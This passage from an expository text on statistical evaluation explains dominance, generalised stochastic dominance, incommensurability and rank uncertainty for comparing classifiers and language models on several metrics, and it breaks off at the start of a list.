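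Calibration makes dominance easier to check. A forecast of the mean is calibrated if, whenever it takes a given value, such as 20, the outcomes average that value. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows that one calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when its values are more spread out, in a sense closely related to second-order stochastic dominance. More spread is an advantage here because it reflects more information, whereas it was a disadvantage when we compared report scores with the same average. The result holds only for calibrated forecasts. The faulty calendar forecast, for example, varies more than the correct one because of its errors.

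Dominance is unusual even among calibrated forecasts. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) compares such forecasts using Lorenz curves, which economists use to show income inequality, and reports that pairs of curves that never cross are very rare in practice. If two curves cross only once, one forecast can still dominate over a smaller class of loss functions. As with partial knowledge of the weights, ruling out some loss functions lets evaluators rank more pairs.

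Insurers face the same problem when they choose models to set premiums. According to *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), neither of two common kinds of machine-learning model, gradient boosting and neural networks, should be expected to dominate the other when they are about equally accurate. It also notes that random variation in claims distorts the Murphy diagram, so a small crossing of the curves may be due to chance. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) offers a statistical test of whether one forecast outperforms another under all consistent loss functions.

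A Murphy diagram can help even when no forecast dominates. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses one to compare simulated forecasters who predict the time until an event. Two of them had nearly identical curves for thresholds up to six months, although one had little information and the other had more. Someone whose decisions depend only on that period could use either forecaster, regardless of which is better over longer periods.

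## Generalised stochastic dominance with mixed scales

A Murphy diagram compares forecasts of a single quantity, but benchmarks often record several metrics on many data sets, and these metrics can have different kinds of scale. A metric is *cardinal* if the sizes of differences are meaningful. With accuracy, for example, a gain of four percentage points is twice a gain of two. A metric is *ordinal* if only the order is meaningful, as when doctors rate reports as poor, fair or good. *Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD)* can use both kinds together. Under GSD, one system dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the scales of the metrics.

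Even with one metric, the GSD ranking depends on whether the scores are ordinal or cardinal. The three systems that wrote reports on scans scored 2, 5, 5 and 8 (G), 4, 4, 6 and 6 (H), and 9, 7, 7 and 3 (J). If these scores are ordinal, GSD is the same as first-order dominance and ranks only J above G. If they are cardinal, an extra point has the same value anywhere on the scale, so GSD compares the averages. J's average of 6.5 puts it above both G and H, which tie at 5. Cardinal GSD therefore doesn't include the preference for less spread-out scores that put H above G under second-order dominance.

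### From scales to utility functions

In 2023, Jansen and colleagues applied GSD to classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues refined the method in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (2024). A *score vector* lists a classifier's scores on one data set, where higher scores are better. The method has four steps. The first two each define an ordering, and together these orderings form a *preference system*.

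1. *An ordering of score vectors.* One score vector is at least as good as another if it is at least as high on every metric. With accuracy and speed as the metrics, (0.9, fast) ranks above (0.8, medium), but (0.9, slow) and (0.8, fast) stay unranked.
2. *An ordering of improvements.* An improvement is a move from one score vector to another that is at least as good. One improvement is at least as large as another if its gain is at least as large on every cardinal metric and its range contains the other's range on every ordinal metric. A move from slow to fast contains a move from medium to fast. But nobody knows whether a move from slow to medium is larger than one from medium to fast, so those two stay unranked.
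3. *Utility functions that fit both orderings.* If x is at least as good as y, then u(x) ≥ u(y). If the move from y to x is at least as large as the move from y′ to x′, then u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(x′) − u(y′).
4. *Dominance.* System X dominates system Y if X's average utility over the data sets is at least as high as Y's for every such function u. The dominance is strict if X's average is higher for at least one of them.

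The 2023 version compared improvements only by their cardinal gains, so it treated a gain in an ordinal metric such as speed, with no change in accuracy, as no larger than no gain at all. The 2024 rule for ordinal metrics avoids this problem.

The *GSD-front* is the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates in this sense.

### Three classifiers on four data sets

Jansen and colleagues illustrate the front with three classifiers and four equally likely data sets. Accuracy is cardinal and training speed is ordinal:

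| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.80, medium | 0.90, fast | 0.95, slow |
| 2 | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| 3 | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Classifier 2 is more accurate than classifier 1 on every data set and never slower, so classifier 1 is not on the Pareto front. Classifiers 2 and 3 are both on it, because classifier 3 is more accurate on the first two data sets and classifier 2 is more accurate on the last two.

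GSD does not depend on which data set produced which result. Classifier 2's results, from lowest to highest accuracy, are 0.75 (slow), 0.85 (fast), 0.91 (fast) and 0.96 (slow). Classifier 3 has the same results except that its highest accuracy is 0.99. Classifier 3 therefore dominates classifier 2, and the GSD-front contains only classifier 3.

First-order dominance would give the same answer here, since classifier 3 matches or beats classifier 2 in every pair. The sizes of the differences matter if classifier 3's lowest accuracy is 0.73 instead of 0.75. It is ahead by 0.03 in one pair and behind by 0.02 in another, both with slow training. Under every permitted utility function, the gain of 0.03 is worth at least as much as the loss of 0.02, so classifier 3 still dominates. If its lowest accuracy were 0.70, the loss would be 0.05 and classifier 2 would dominate.

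Every system on the GSD-front is also on the Pareto front, because a classifier that beats another on every data set also has a higher average utility under every permitted function.

### What a cardinal metric assumes

If every combination of scores is possible, the permitted utility functions have a simple form. Two improvements with the same gain in accuracy and the same change in speed must have the same value, however accurate the classifier was to begin with. Utility is therefore a weighted sum of the cardinal metrics, plus a separate term that rises with the ordinal ones. One system dominates another exactly when two conditions hold:

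- its average is at least as high on every cardinal metric;
- it is at least as good by first-order dominance on the ordinal metrics taken together.

In their experiments, Jansen and colleagues apply the orderings only to observed score vectors. This permits more utility functions and so leaves more pairs incomparable. The two conditions are then still necessary for dominance but may not be sufficient.

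They count it as an advantage that GSD accounts for how the metrics vary together, but it does so fully only for ordinal metrics. If completeness is cardinal, removing an invented finding must be worth the same in a complete report as in an incomplete one, so systems K and L tie, although half of K's reports were flawless and none of L's were.

Treating accuracy as cardinal is also a stronger assumption than it looks. An increase from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, yet it counts the same as an increase from 70% to 71%. An evaluator who doubts the assumption can treat accuracy as ordinal, but can then rank fewer systems.

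### The linear program and the threshold

A computer can check for dominance without trying every utility function. It treats the utility of each observed score vector as an unknown between 0 and 1, with 0 for the worst possible vector and 1 for the best. Each comparison in the two orderings becomes a linear inequality between these unknowns. A *linear program*, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under such inequalities, then finds the utility function least favourable to X compared with Y. If X's average utility is still at least as high as Y's under that function, X dominates Y. Otherwise, an evaluator with that utility function would prefer Y.

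The 2023 version can also exclude utility functions that are nearly flat. Every strict improvement must then raise utility by at least a threshold δ, and a strictly larger improvement must raise it by at least δ more than a smaller one. Raising δ excludes more utility functions, so it can make more pairs comparable but can't make a comparable pair incomparable.

The largest possible δ depends on the data. Utility can rise by at most 1 in total, so a chain of 101 score vectors, each better than the last, rules out any δ above 0.01. An experiment with more data sets usually has longer chains, which make the largest possible δ smaller. It is therefore hard to defend interpreting δ as the smallest difference in utility that an evaluator notices. Jansen and colleagues use it mainly to make their statistical tests more sensitive.

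### Testing whether a system belongs to the front

The data sets in a benchmark are usually a sample from a larger population, so dominance in the sample may be due to chance. Ideally, a test would assume that X does not dominate Y and look for evidence against this. In *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2023) explain that this assumption covers too many situations to have a clear worst case. They instead test the assumption that Y dominates X. Rejecting it shows that Y does not dominate X, but the two may still be incomparable.

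This is enough for the front, because a classifier belongs to it if no rival dominates it. The test compares the classifier with each rival in three steps:

1. Find the utility function that is least favourable to the rival, and calculate the rival's average utility minus the classifier's. A strongly negative result is evidence that the rival does not dominate.
2. Pool the score vectors of both, divide them at random into two groups of the original size and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
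3. Reject the rival's dominance at the 5% level if the original result is lower than at least 95% of the random ones.

If the test rejects dominance by each rival, the classifier is significantly on the front. A stricter version divides the 5% significance level by the number of rivals and identifies which rivals do not dominate the classifier.

The random division ignores which scores come from the same data set. A hard data set tends to lower every classifier's score, so swapping the two classifiers' results within each data set would probably detect more differences.

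The test also assumes that the data sets are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful when people choose them for convenience. Jansen and colleagues therefore check how many data sets could come from other populations without overturning the conclusion. If k of s data sets may be contaminated this way, the original result must be lower than the random ones by more than 2k/(s − k). With 7 contaminated data sets out of 80, this margin is 0.19, on a scale where the best and worst possible scores differ by 1.

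### Experiments with classifiers

Jansen and colleagues tried the method on three public collections of data sets. The classifiers are old and small by current standards, so the results are useful mainly as a test of the method.

The 2023 experiment compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets from the UCI repository. Four used decision trees and four were regression models. The three metrics, all treated as cardinal, were accuracy, AUC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities.

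Gradient boosting, which builds many small trees one after another, dominated every other classifier even with δ at zero. Random forests and boosted stumps, two other methods that combine trees, came next and were incomparable with each other. First-order dominance ranked only two of the 28 pairs, placing gradient boosting and boosted stumps above a single decision tree.

Gradient boosting had a small lead over random forests. Its average AUC was 0.886, compared with 0.880, and its average accuracy was 0.853, compared with 0.848. Random forests had the higher AUC on six of the 16 data sets.

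Raising the threshold δ to 0.004 placed ridge regression above lasso and elastic net. At 0.0077, the highest possible value, ordinary regression ranked above all three. Random forests and boosted stumps remained incomparable at every threshold, as did lasso and elastic net.

The tests confirmed much less. With δ at zero, one of the 56 tests (two for each pair) was significant, and none was after correction for the number of tests. Raising δ to 0.00001 left the order in the sample unchanged but made the tests more sensitive. Jansen and colleagues then report 11 significant results for the set as a whole: every other classifier beat the single tree, and gradient boosting also beat four more. The strictest common correction, which divides the 5% significance level by 56, would keep only four, all against the single tree. A milder correction that limits the expected share of false findings would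 keep all 11. A significant result shows only that the lower-ranked classifier does not dominate the higher-ranked one.

Simulations also supported using a small positive δ. Jansen and colleagues created seven artificial classifiers with a known order and drew samples of 7 to 18 data sets. In all 12 scenarios, tests with δ = 0.00001 recovered the true order at least as well as tests with δ = 0. Both versions did at least as well as separate rank tests that had to be significant on every metric.

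The 2024 study compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML, a platform where users upload results. The researchers treated accuracy as cardinal. They sorted training time and prediction time into ten categories each and treated them as ordinal, because both depend on the computer.

All seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, which is unsurprising because a classifier is excluded only if a rival is at least as good on all 240 combinations of data set and metric. The GSD-front in the sample contained a single decision tree, random forests and k-nearest neighbours (which classifies a case by its most similar known cases). The single tree dominated the other four classifiers.

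Ordinary dominance on the three averages is much simpler and produces the same four comparisons and the same front. The single tree had a higher average accuracy than each of those four classifiers, and it was faster on average in both training and prediction. It does not dominate random forests, which were more accurate, or k-nearest neighbours, which trained faster. GSD also shows that the tree's advantage in speed does not depend on how one averages the times.

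One of the four was the support vector machine (SVM), which separates categories with a boundary as far as possible from the cases on either side. It was more accurate than the single tree on 41 of the 80 data sets, but the tree had the higher average accuracy, 83.1% against 81.1%. The tree matched or beat the SVM on all three metrics on 36 data sets, and the SVM did not do the same on any. These results may be unfair to the SVM, because OpenML's users choose their own settings and some classifiers need more careful tuning than others.

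The researchers then tested whether the SVM belongs to the front. They could reject dominance by four of its six rivals, but not by the single tree or logistic regression. The four rejections would hold even if up to 7 of the 80 data sets were contaminated. The robust result is therefore only that the SVM is on the front of a group that excludes the tree, the one classifier that dominated it in the sample.

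The third experiment used 62 data sets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB) to test a new classifier, CRE, that one of the researchers had helped to develop. The experiment used one cardinal metric, accuracy on the original data, and two ordinal metrics, accuracy after random changes to 20% of the inputs and accuracy after random changes to 20% of the category labels. None of the five tests was significant, so the study found no evidence that CRE belongs to the front. In the sample, random forests dominated CRE, and the five classifiers other than CRE formed the front.

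GSD ranked random forests above only one of their five rivals, CRE. Ordinary dominance on the averages would have ranked them above all five, because they had the highest average on all three metrics.

### Human and machine text

In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues applied the method to writing. They took 50 prompts, half from Wikipedia and half from news articles, and collected six continuations of each. A person wrote one, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, produced the other five, each with a different *decoding strategy*, a rule for choosing the next piece of text from the model's probabilities.

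Two of the researchers rated every text from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. These ratings were ordinal. The cardinal metric was Q\*Text, an automatic score that combines predictability, variety and coherence. The averages were:

| Source of the text | Q\*Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Top-p sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
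| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

All five tests were significant at the 5% level, so none of the decoding strategies dominates the human text, which places it on the GSD-front. Garces Arias and colleagues stress that this does not make human text superior, and they did not test whether it dominates the strategies. It did have the best average on all three metrics, which suggests that it was better than this model's output. The result is also only weak evidence about current language models, which are far stronger than Qwen 2.5 7B.

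The finding is also fragile, because it holds only if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from a different population, whereas the result for the SVM held with up to 7 of 80 data sets. Garces Arias and colleagues note that human ratings can also break the assumption of independence, because an unusually good text may affect how people rate the next ones. The two raters agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance), although 83% of their ratings were within one point of each other.

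Q\*Text also brings back the weighting that GSD is meant to avoid. It is a composite score with nine parameters, which its developers tuned to match earlier human ratings. Using predictability, variety and coherence as separate metrics would have avoided fixed weights but left more pairs incomparable.

### Scores from different data sets

GSD assumes that a score means the same on every data set. In the example with three classifiers, it compares an accuracy of 0.99 on data set 1 with one of 0.96 on data set 4, which is reasonable only if accuracy is equally valuable on both. Jansen and colleagues require evaluators to make scores comparable first, and believe evaluators can do this if they specify the task in enough detail. If the data sets are of different kinds, they suggest comparing classifiers separately within each kind.

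A common alternative is to rank the classifiers on each data set and average the ranks, which avoids comparing scores across data sets. But adding a third classifier can reverse the order of two others. Suppose the first classifier beats the second on three data sets out of five, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. A third classifier beats both on those three data sets and comes between them on the other two. The average ranks of the first two are then 2.4 and 2.2, so the second now ranks ahead of the first, although their scores have not changed.

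Adding a classifier can affect how GSD compares two others in a sample, because the new classifier's score vectors add inequalities to the linear program. These inequalities can make an incomparable pair comparable, but they can't reverse strict dominance.

### Computation and adoption

The number of inequalities can grow with the fourth power of the number of different score vectors. Two classifiers on 80 data sets have up to 160 score vectors, which form up to 12,720 ordered pairs and over 160 million comparisons between improvements. Two language models on the 5,000 instructions that Nitsure and colleagues used could require more than a quadrillion comparisons. The test must also solve the linear program again for every random division.

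Evaluators could avoid most of this work by applying the orderings to every possible combination of scores. They would then only need to compare averages on the cardinal metrics and check first-order dominance on the ordinal ones. This would rank more pairs but rely more heavily on the assumption that equal differences have equal value.

GSD has also been slow to spread. The experiments on classifiers and text all come from overlapping teams, mostly in Munich and Leipzig, who have also applied GSD to data on poverty, finance and medicine. In a survey of papers on text generation, Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share evaluating several metrics jointly fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024, while the share reporting them separately rose from 83.9% to 88.0%. One reason for GSD's slow spread may be that many researchers want to know which system is best, whereas Jansen and colleagues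 recommend GSD mainly for checking whether a new system could improve on existing ones.

In *Beyond Arrow*, some of the same researchers ask when a full ranking is possible (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026). They let each metric vote on every pair of language models and look for patterns in the votes that rule out contradictory majorities. One such pattern held in all 57 subjects of a benchmark for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. This approach needs no linear program, but it discards the cardinal information that GSD uses, because a vote counts the same whether a model wins by a little or a lot.

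## Incomparability, ties and missing evidence

Every form of dominance leaves some pairs of systems unranked, and a gap in a ranking can have four different causes:

1. *The systems are equal.* Systems B and E, for example, both had the profile (6, 8, 3).
2. *They trade one error for another.* A misses fewer cases than B but raises more false alarms.
3. *The data are too few to tell.* One system may dominate the other, but nobody has tested enough cases to find out.
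4. *The values at stake give no answer.* People know both profiles and have thought about how harmful each error is, but they still can't say which system is better overall.

We can choose between equal systems on price, settle a trade-off by setting an exchange rate between errors, and fill in missing data with more testing. A trade-off means only that each system does better than the other on some error, and many trade-offs are easy to resolve. C and D are incomparable, yet many people would quickly choose D. People's values fail to settle the choice only if it stays open after they have tried to weigh the errors.

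### The small-improvement test

Suppose a hospital's doctors have studied A, with the profile (4, 12, 3), and B, with (6, 8, 3), and judge that neither is better overall. One explanation is that A and B are equally good. To test this, imagine a system A+ with the profile (4, 11.9, 3), the same as A but with slightly fewer false alarms. A+ dominates A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. But doctors who can't choose between A and B will probably find it just as hard to choose between A+ and B. If they are right that A+ is not better than B, then A and B are not equally good.

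The tie between A and B is fragile because it holds only if one percentage point of missed cases is exactly as bad as two points of false alarms. At that exchange rate, A+ beats B. If the doctors instead find any exchange rate from 1.5 to 3 reasonable, A+ and B remain unranked, because A+ wins at rates above 1.95 and loses at rates below it. B would still beat A at some of these exchange rates unless A's false-alarm rate fell to 11%, and A would still beat B at some unless it rose to 14%.

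The distinction matters to buyers. If A and B were tied, a discount of one euro on A would be enough reason to choose it. If they are incomparable, a buyer who wrongly treats them as interchangeable might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with a worse system than she started with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of this argument in Leonard Savage's 1954 work. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers still disagree about what explains such cases.

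### Incommensurability, parity and vagueness

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that two options can be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In his example, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

The main attraction of this view is that it takes people's considered judgments at face value. The main objection is that the same judgments could have another explanation. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is merely vague. There might also be a correct ranking that people don't know. If Raz is right about A and B, evaluators should leave the pair unranked and tell readers that further testing will not produce a ranking.

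Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, agrees that in such cases neither option is better and the two are not equal. But she argues that they can still be comparable, through a fourth relation she calls being *on a par*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that, between such different artists, a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is therefore comparable with Mozart.

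Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague and that Chang's argument relies on that vagueness. The ancient paradox of the heap has the same form. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap.

Dominance violates Chang's rule about small changes. B dominates a system with the profile (6, 60, 3) but is incomparable with one whose profile is (5.9, 60, 3). Most doctors would call B better than either, so a lack of dominance is not evidence that two systems are on a par.

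If A and B are on a par, evaluators can publish a positive finding that a buyer could reasonably choose either. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's more precise account, two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. The doctors' range of exchange rates fits this account well, because a rate of 3 favours A and a rate of 1.5 favours B.

Overlapping ranges of overall scores would be a poor way to show parity between systems. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such intervals can't represent parity. Rabinowicz notes that a list of numbers might still represent items that no single number can, and an error profile is such a list.

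John Broome, an economist and philosopher, attributes hard comparisons to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B.

Broome's argument uses a series of versions of A with ever fewer false alarms, from one that is clearly worse than B to one that is clearly better. If Raz is right, there is a zone in between where it is false that either system is better. The edge of this zone is surely blurred, so for some versions it should be false that B is better but unclear whether A is. Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out. It holds that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The zone would then need sharp edges, so Broome concludes that it consists entirely of vague cases.

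Philosophers have published many counterexamples to the principle, and dominance provides one. Suppose system X clearly misses fewer cases than system Y, but it is borderline whether X's reports are at least as readable as Y's. Then Y does not dominate X, and it is unclear whether X dominates Y. The principle wrongly implies that X dominates Y.

A simpler argument for vagueness is that everyone already accepts that it exists. Chang replies that vague cases and hard comparisons feel different once someone decides them arbitrarily. If a club decides that a borderline man counts as bald, nothing remains to be discovered, but if a hospital decreed that A is better than B, its doctors could still ask which system is better for patients. This reply is persuasive for important choices, although a defender of vagueness could say that the question only seems to remain open.

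If Broome is right, evaluators should publish the range of reasonable exchange rates and the result at each one. Someone may then have to choose a cutoff, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood. If the obstacle is ignorance about values, research into how much each error harms patients might eventually produce a ranking.

Evaluators don't have to settle this dispute to publish the profiles and the rate at which the choice flips, and none of the theories supports calling A and B tied.

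### How noise hides dominance

The small-improvement test assumes that people know the profiles exactly, but real profiles are estimated from samples. Among 900 healthy patients, A and A+ differ by about one false alarm.

Suppose X is truly better than Y on five metrics and each comparison has a 90% chance of being correct. If the comparisons are independent, X wins all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Otherwise, the systems almost always look incomparable. Noise reverses the dominance only if Y wins all five comparisons, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

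Noise can also create apparent dominance. If two systems are equal and no scores tie, one of them beats the other on all five metrics in one sample out of 16. If X is truly better on four metrics and worse on the fifth, with each comparison again 90% reliable, X appears to dominate in 6.6% of samples.

### Testing for dominance on every metric

The *intersection-union test* limits false claims of dominance. Evaluators test each metric separately at the 5% level and conclude that X is better on all of them only if every test is significant. With the permutation test for the GSD-front, they instead look for evidence against a rival's dominance.

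Testing many metrics usually requires a correction, because each test adds a chance of a false positive. If X and Y are equal on five independent metrics, the chance that at least one test wrongly favours X is 23%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) therefore requires a correction when a product change counts as a success if it improves at least one metric.

The intersection-union test needs no correction for the number of metrics tested. If there is a metric on which X is not better, evaluators can wrongly conclude that X dominates only if they get a false positive on that metric. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other metrics they test. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that the test is usually even stricter. For example, if two systems are equal on five independent metrics, a false claim of dominance would require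 five false positives at once.

The cost is a loss of *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference:

| Independent metrics | X leads on all, if each comparison is right 90% of the time | All tests significant, if each has 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% |

Power falls less when the metrics are positively correlated. If all the tests succeeded or failed together, power would stay at 80% for any number of metrics.

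Drug trials face the same problem. According to *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, regulators require a significant effect on several outcomes for some disorders, including migraine and Alzheimer's disease. For a medium-sized effect and 80% power, a trial with one outcome needs 64 patients per group and a trial that must succeed on two needs 83, according to *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* The same calculation gives about 108 for five independent outcomes. Adding metrics therefore increases the required sample size by less than the loss of power suggests, as long as the differences are equally large.

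The smallest difference usually determines the sample size needed to confirm dominance. A appears to dominate C, with 4% against 7% missed cases and 12% against 13% false alarms. If these rates come from 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients, and the two systems' errors are unrelated, neither difference is significant. For an 80% chance of confirming A's lead on missed cases, a study would need about 700 diseased patients. For the same chance on false alarms, it would need about 13,500 healthy ones.

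Requiring a significant lead on every metric is also stricter than dominance, which allows ties. Evaluators cannot prove from a sample that two rates are exactly equal, so they have to choose a *margin*, the largest disadvantage they are willing to ignore. They then test whether X is better on at least one metric and no worse than the margin allows on the rest. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (2023) develops a joint test of this kind for clinical trials, with a single adjusted significance level for both parts.

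*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies the first part to image generators. It accepts a new training method as no worse than the baseline only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval clears the margin on each of two benchmarks.

When developers apply a margin at every update, small losses can add up. With a margin of one percentage point, evaluators could accept a rise in missed cases from 4% to 4.9%, and at the next update a rise from 4.9% to 5.8%. Comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous version would reveal the decline.

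To show that A and B each do better on one type of error, evaluators need a significant result in each direction. Failing to prove that one system dominates the other is not enough. In the same sample of 1,000 patients, B raises 72 false alarms and A raises 108, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But A misses four cases and B misses six, which could easily be chance. The data therefore support only B's advantage on false alarms. With more patients, A's lead on missed cases might disappear, and B might dominate A.

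### Why noisy scores flatter the front

Winners' scores are usually too high because selection favours models that were lucky. Suppose that 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and that each tries it ten times. The highest score will average about 79%, although no model is better than the others.

The same thing happens on a Pareto front. Systems appear on it partly because their measured scores are higher than their true performance warrants, and a system that is truly dominated can appear on it because of a lucky score on a single dimension.

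Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured this bias for 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts at every question by every model. Their frontier shows the best average accuracy possible at each cost if an ideal selector picks the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost for each question, rather than one model for all questions. Because the selector chooses a winner separately for every question, luck can affect the result many times.

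They corrected the bias in two ways:

- *Extrapolation.* They calculated how the frontier's apparent accuracy changes as the number of attempts grows, fitted a curve and estimated where it would level off with unlimited attempts.
- *A statistical model.* They estimated the difficulty and topic of each question and each model's ability on each topic. This combines evidence from many questions, so a lucky run on one of them counts for less.

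On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the correction lowered the frontier's accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%. The average over all 16 benchmarks fell only from 89.4% to 88.8%, partly because models solve many of the questions every time, so luck has little effect on them. Uncorrected costs were more misleading. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, the uncorrected cost was 35% lower than the corrected one.

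The corrections are themselves uncertain. In simulations, the bias followed a simple curve only with about 50 or more attempts. The researchers had ten, so they had to use a more flexible curve. They checked it against the statistical model and tested it on artificial data with known answers.

After correction, the ideal selector still made 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark. That figure is an upper limit, since the selector is given the model most likely to succeed on each question. Chen's real routers achieved almost none of a similar potential gain.

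For a front of whole systems, a simpler way to avoid selection bias is to choose the front on half of the test cases and publish its scores on the other half. However, each half gives less precise estimates than the full set.

Evaluators can also keep testing until they are confident which models belong to the front. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) proposes a way to do this with human votes between pairs of models. Its algorithm estimates how often each model beats a random opponent on each skill, accepts or rejects a model once the evidence about it is clear, and uses further votes on the rest. The final front is correct with a probability that the evaluator sets beforehand, provided that the votes follow a standard statistical model and no gap that matters is exactly zero. The number of votes grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap, so halving that gap can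 require four times as many votes.

Shan and colleagues remove a model only if a rival is strictly better on every skill, which avoids having to prove ties. They add that a user who cares only about a skill on which two models tie has no reason to discard either. This rule makes the front larger. For example, a system with the profile (6, 30, 3) would stay on it beside B, even though it flags almost four times as many healthy patients as B.

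### Confidence sets for ranks

Noise also affects rankings on a single score. A *confidence set for ranks* lists the ranks a system could plausibly have. The usual method tests every pair of systems. If X is one of 20 systems and the tests show that three are better than X and ten are worse, X ranks somewhere from 4th to 10th.

*TraceDance* (2026) gives such ranges for nine language models on 107 benchmarks built from records of real agent use. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, 33.5%, and came first in 99.9% of random resamples of the benchmarks. The next four models had ranges between 2nd and 5th place, and the last four ranked from 6th to 9th. Neighbouring models within each group did not differ significantly.

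Resampling can make a system's estimated range of ranks too narrow when it is truly tied with others. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated systems with known scores. With ties, ranges from resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges from pairwise tests. They counted a range as correct only if it included every rank the tied systems could share.

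Rank ranges rarely form groups as neat as those in *TraceDance*, because "not significantly different" is not transitive. Sankaran and colleagues had the same problem with running times. Suppose three systems score 80%, 78.5% and 77%, and the test can detect only differences of two points or more. Then only the first and third differ significantly.

If tests show that the first of three systems is better than the third but don't separate the second from either, the second has no single natural group. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) lets groups overlap, so the second system would share one group with the first and another with the third. Overlapping groups show all the test results, whereas a single set of tiers has to leave some out. One common rule places a system one tier below the longest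 chain of proven superiors above it. This puts the first two systems in tier 1 and the third in tier 2, although nobody has shown that the second is better than the third.

The ranges also depend on which source of chance evaluators consider. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent, every model had a single rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The wide ranges are relevant to someone who will use the models on other subjects, because the single ranks apply only to these exact questions.

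With so much data, tiny differences also become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a margin, such as two points of accuracy, and treating smaller differences as practical ties.

In their work on leaderboards, Neuhof and Benjamini distinguish a system's rank on a task that evaluators have already tested from its likely rank on a new task. Testing more cases makes the first more certain. But if a system is truly good at some tasks and bad at others, the range of its likely ranks on a new task stays wide however many tasks evaluators add, because the range reflects trade-offs rather than missing evidence.

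Checking results repeatedly also makes errors more likely, because each check is another chance to be wrong and people tend to stop when the results look decisive. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times as answers arrived. Standard rank sets with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test.

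Their own method had errors in 1.6% of runs. It starts with every possible order of the models, including orders with ties. Three models have 13 such orders. For each pair, imaginary gamblers bet on one model to outscore the other. If that model is not really better, the gamblers are unlikely ever to win a lot of money. The method discards an order once the bets that should fail if that order were true have won enough money on average. It then reports only the comparisons that hold in all the remaining orders, and these form a partial order.

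Khosravi and Huo applied this method to old models on six older benchmarks. For the 20 highest scorers on MMLU, half of the questions confirmed 50% of the pairwise comparisons. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, half of the questions confirmed almost none. After all the questions, the method had confirmed 99% of the comparisons on MMLU and 82% on ARC-Challenge. However, it defines the true order by each model's average on the full benchmark, so these percentages don't show how the models would rank on new questions.

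### What to record for each unranked pair

A blank cell in a table of comparisons hides all these differences. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) at least separates pairs that are "statistically resolved" from those that are not. Evaluators can go further and record the reason for each gap:

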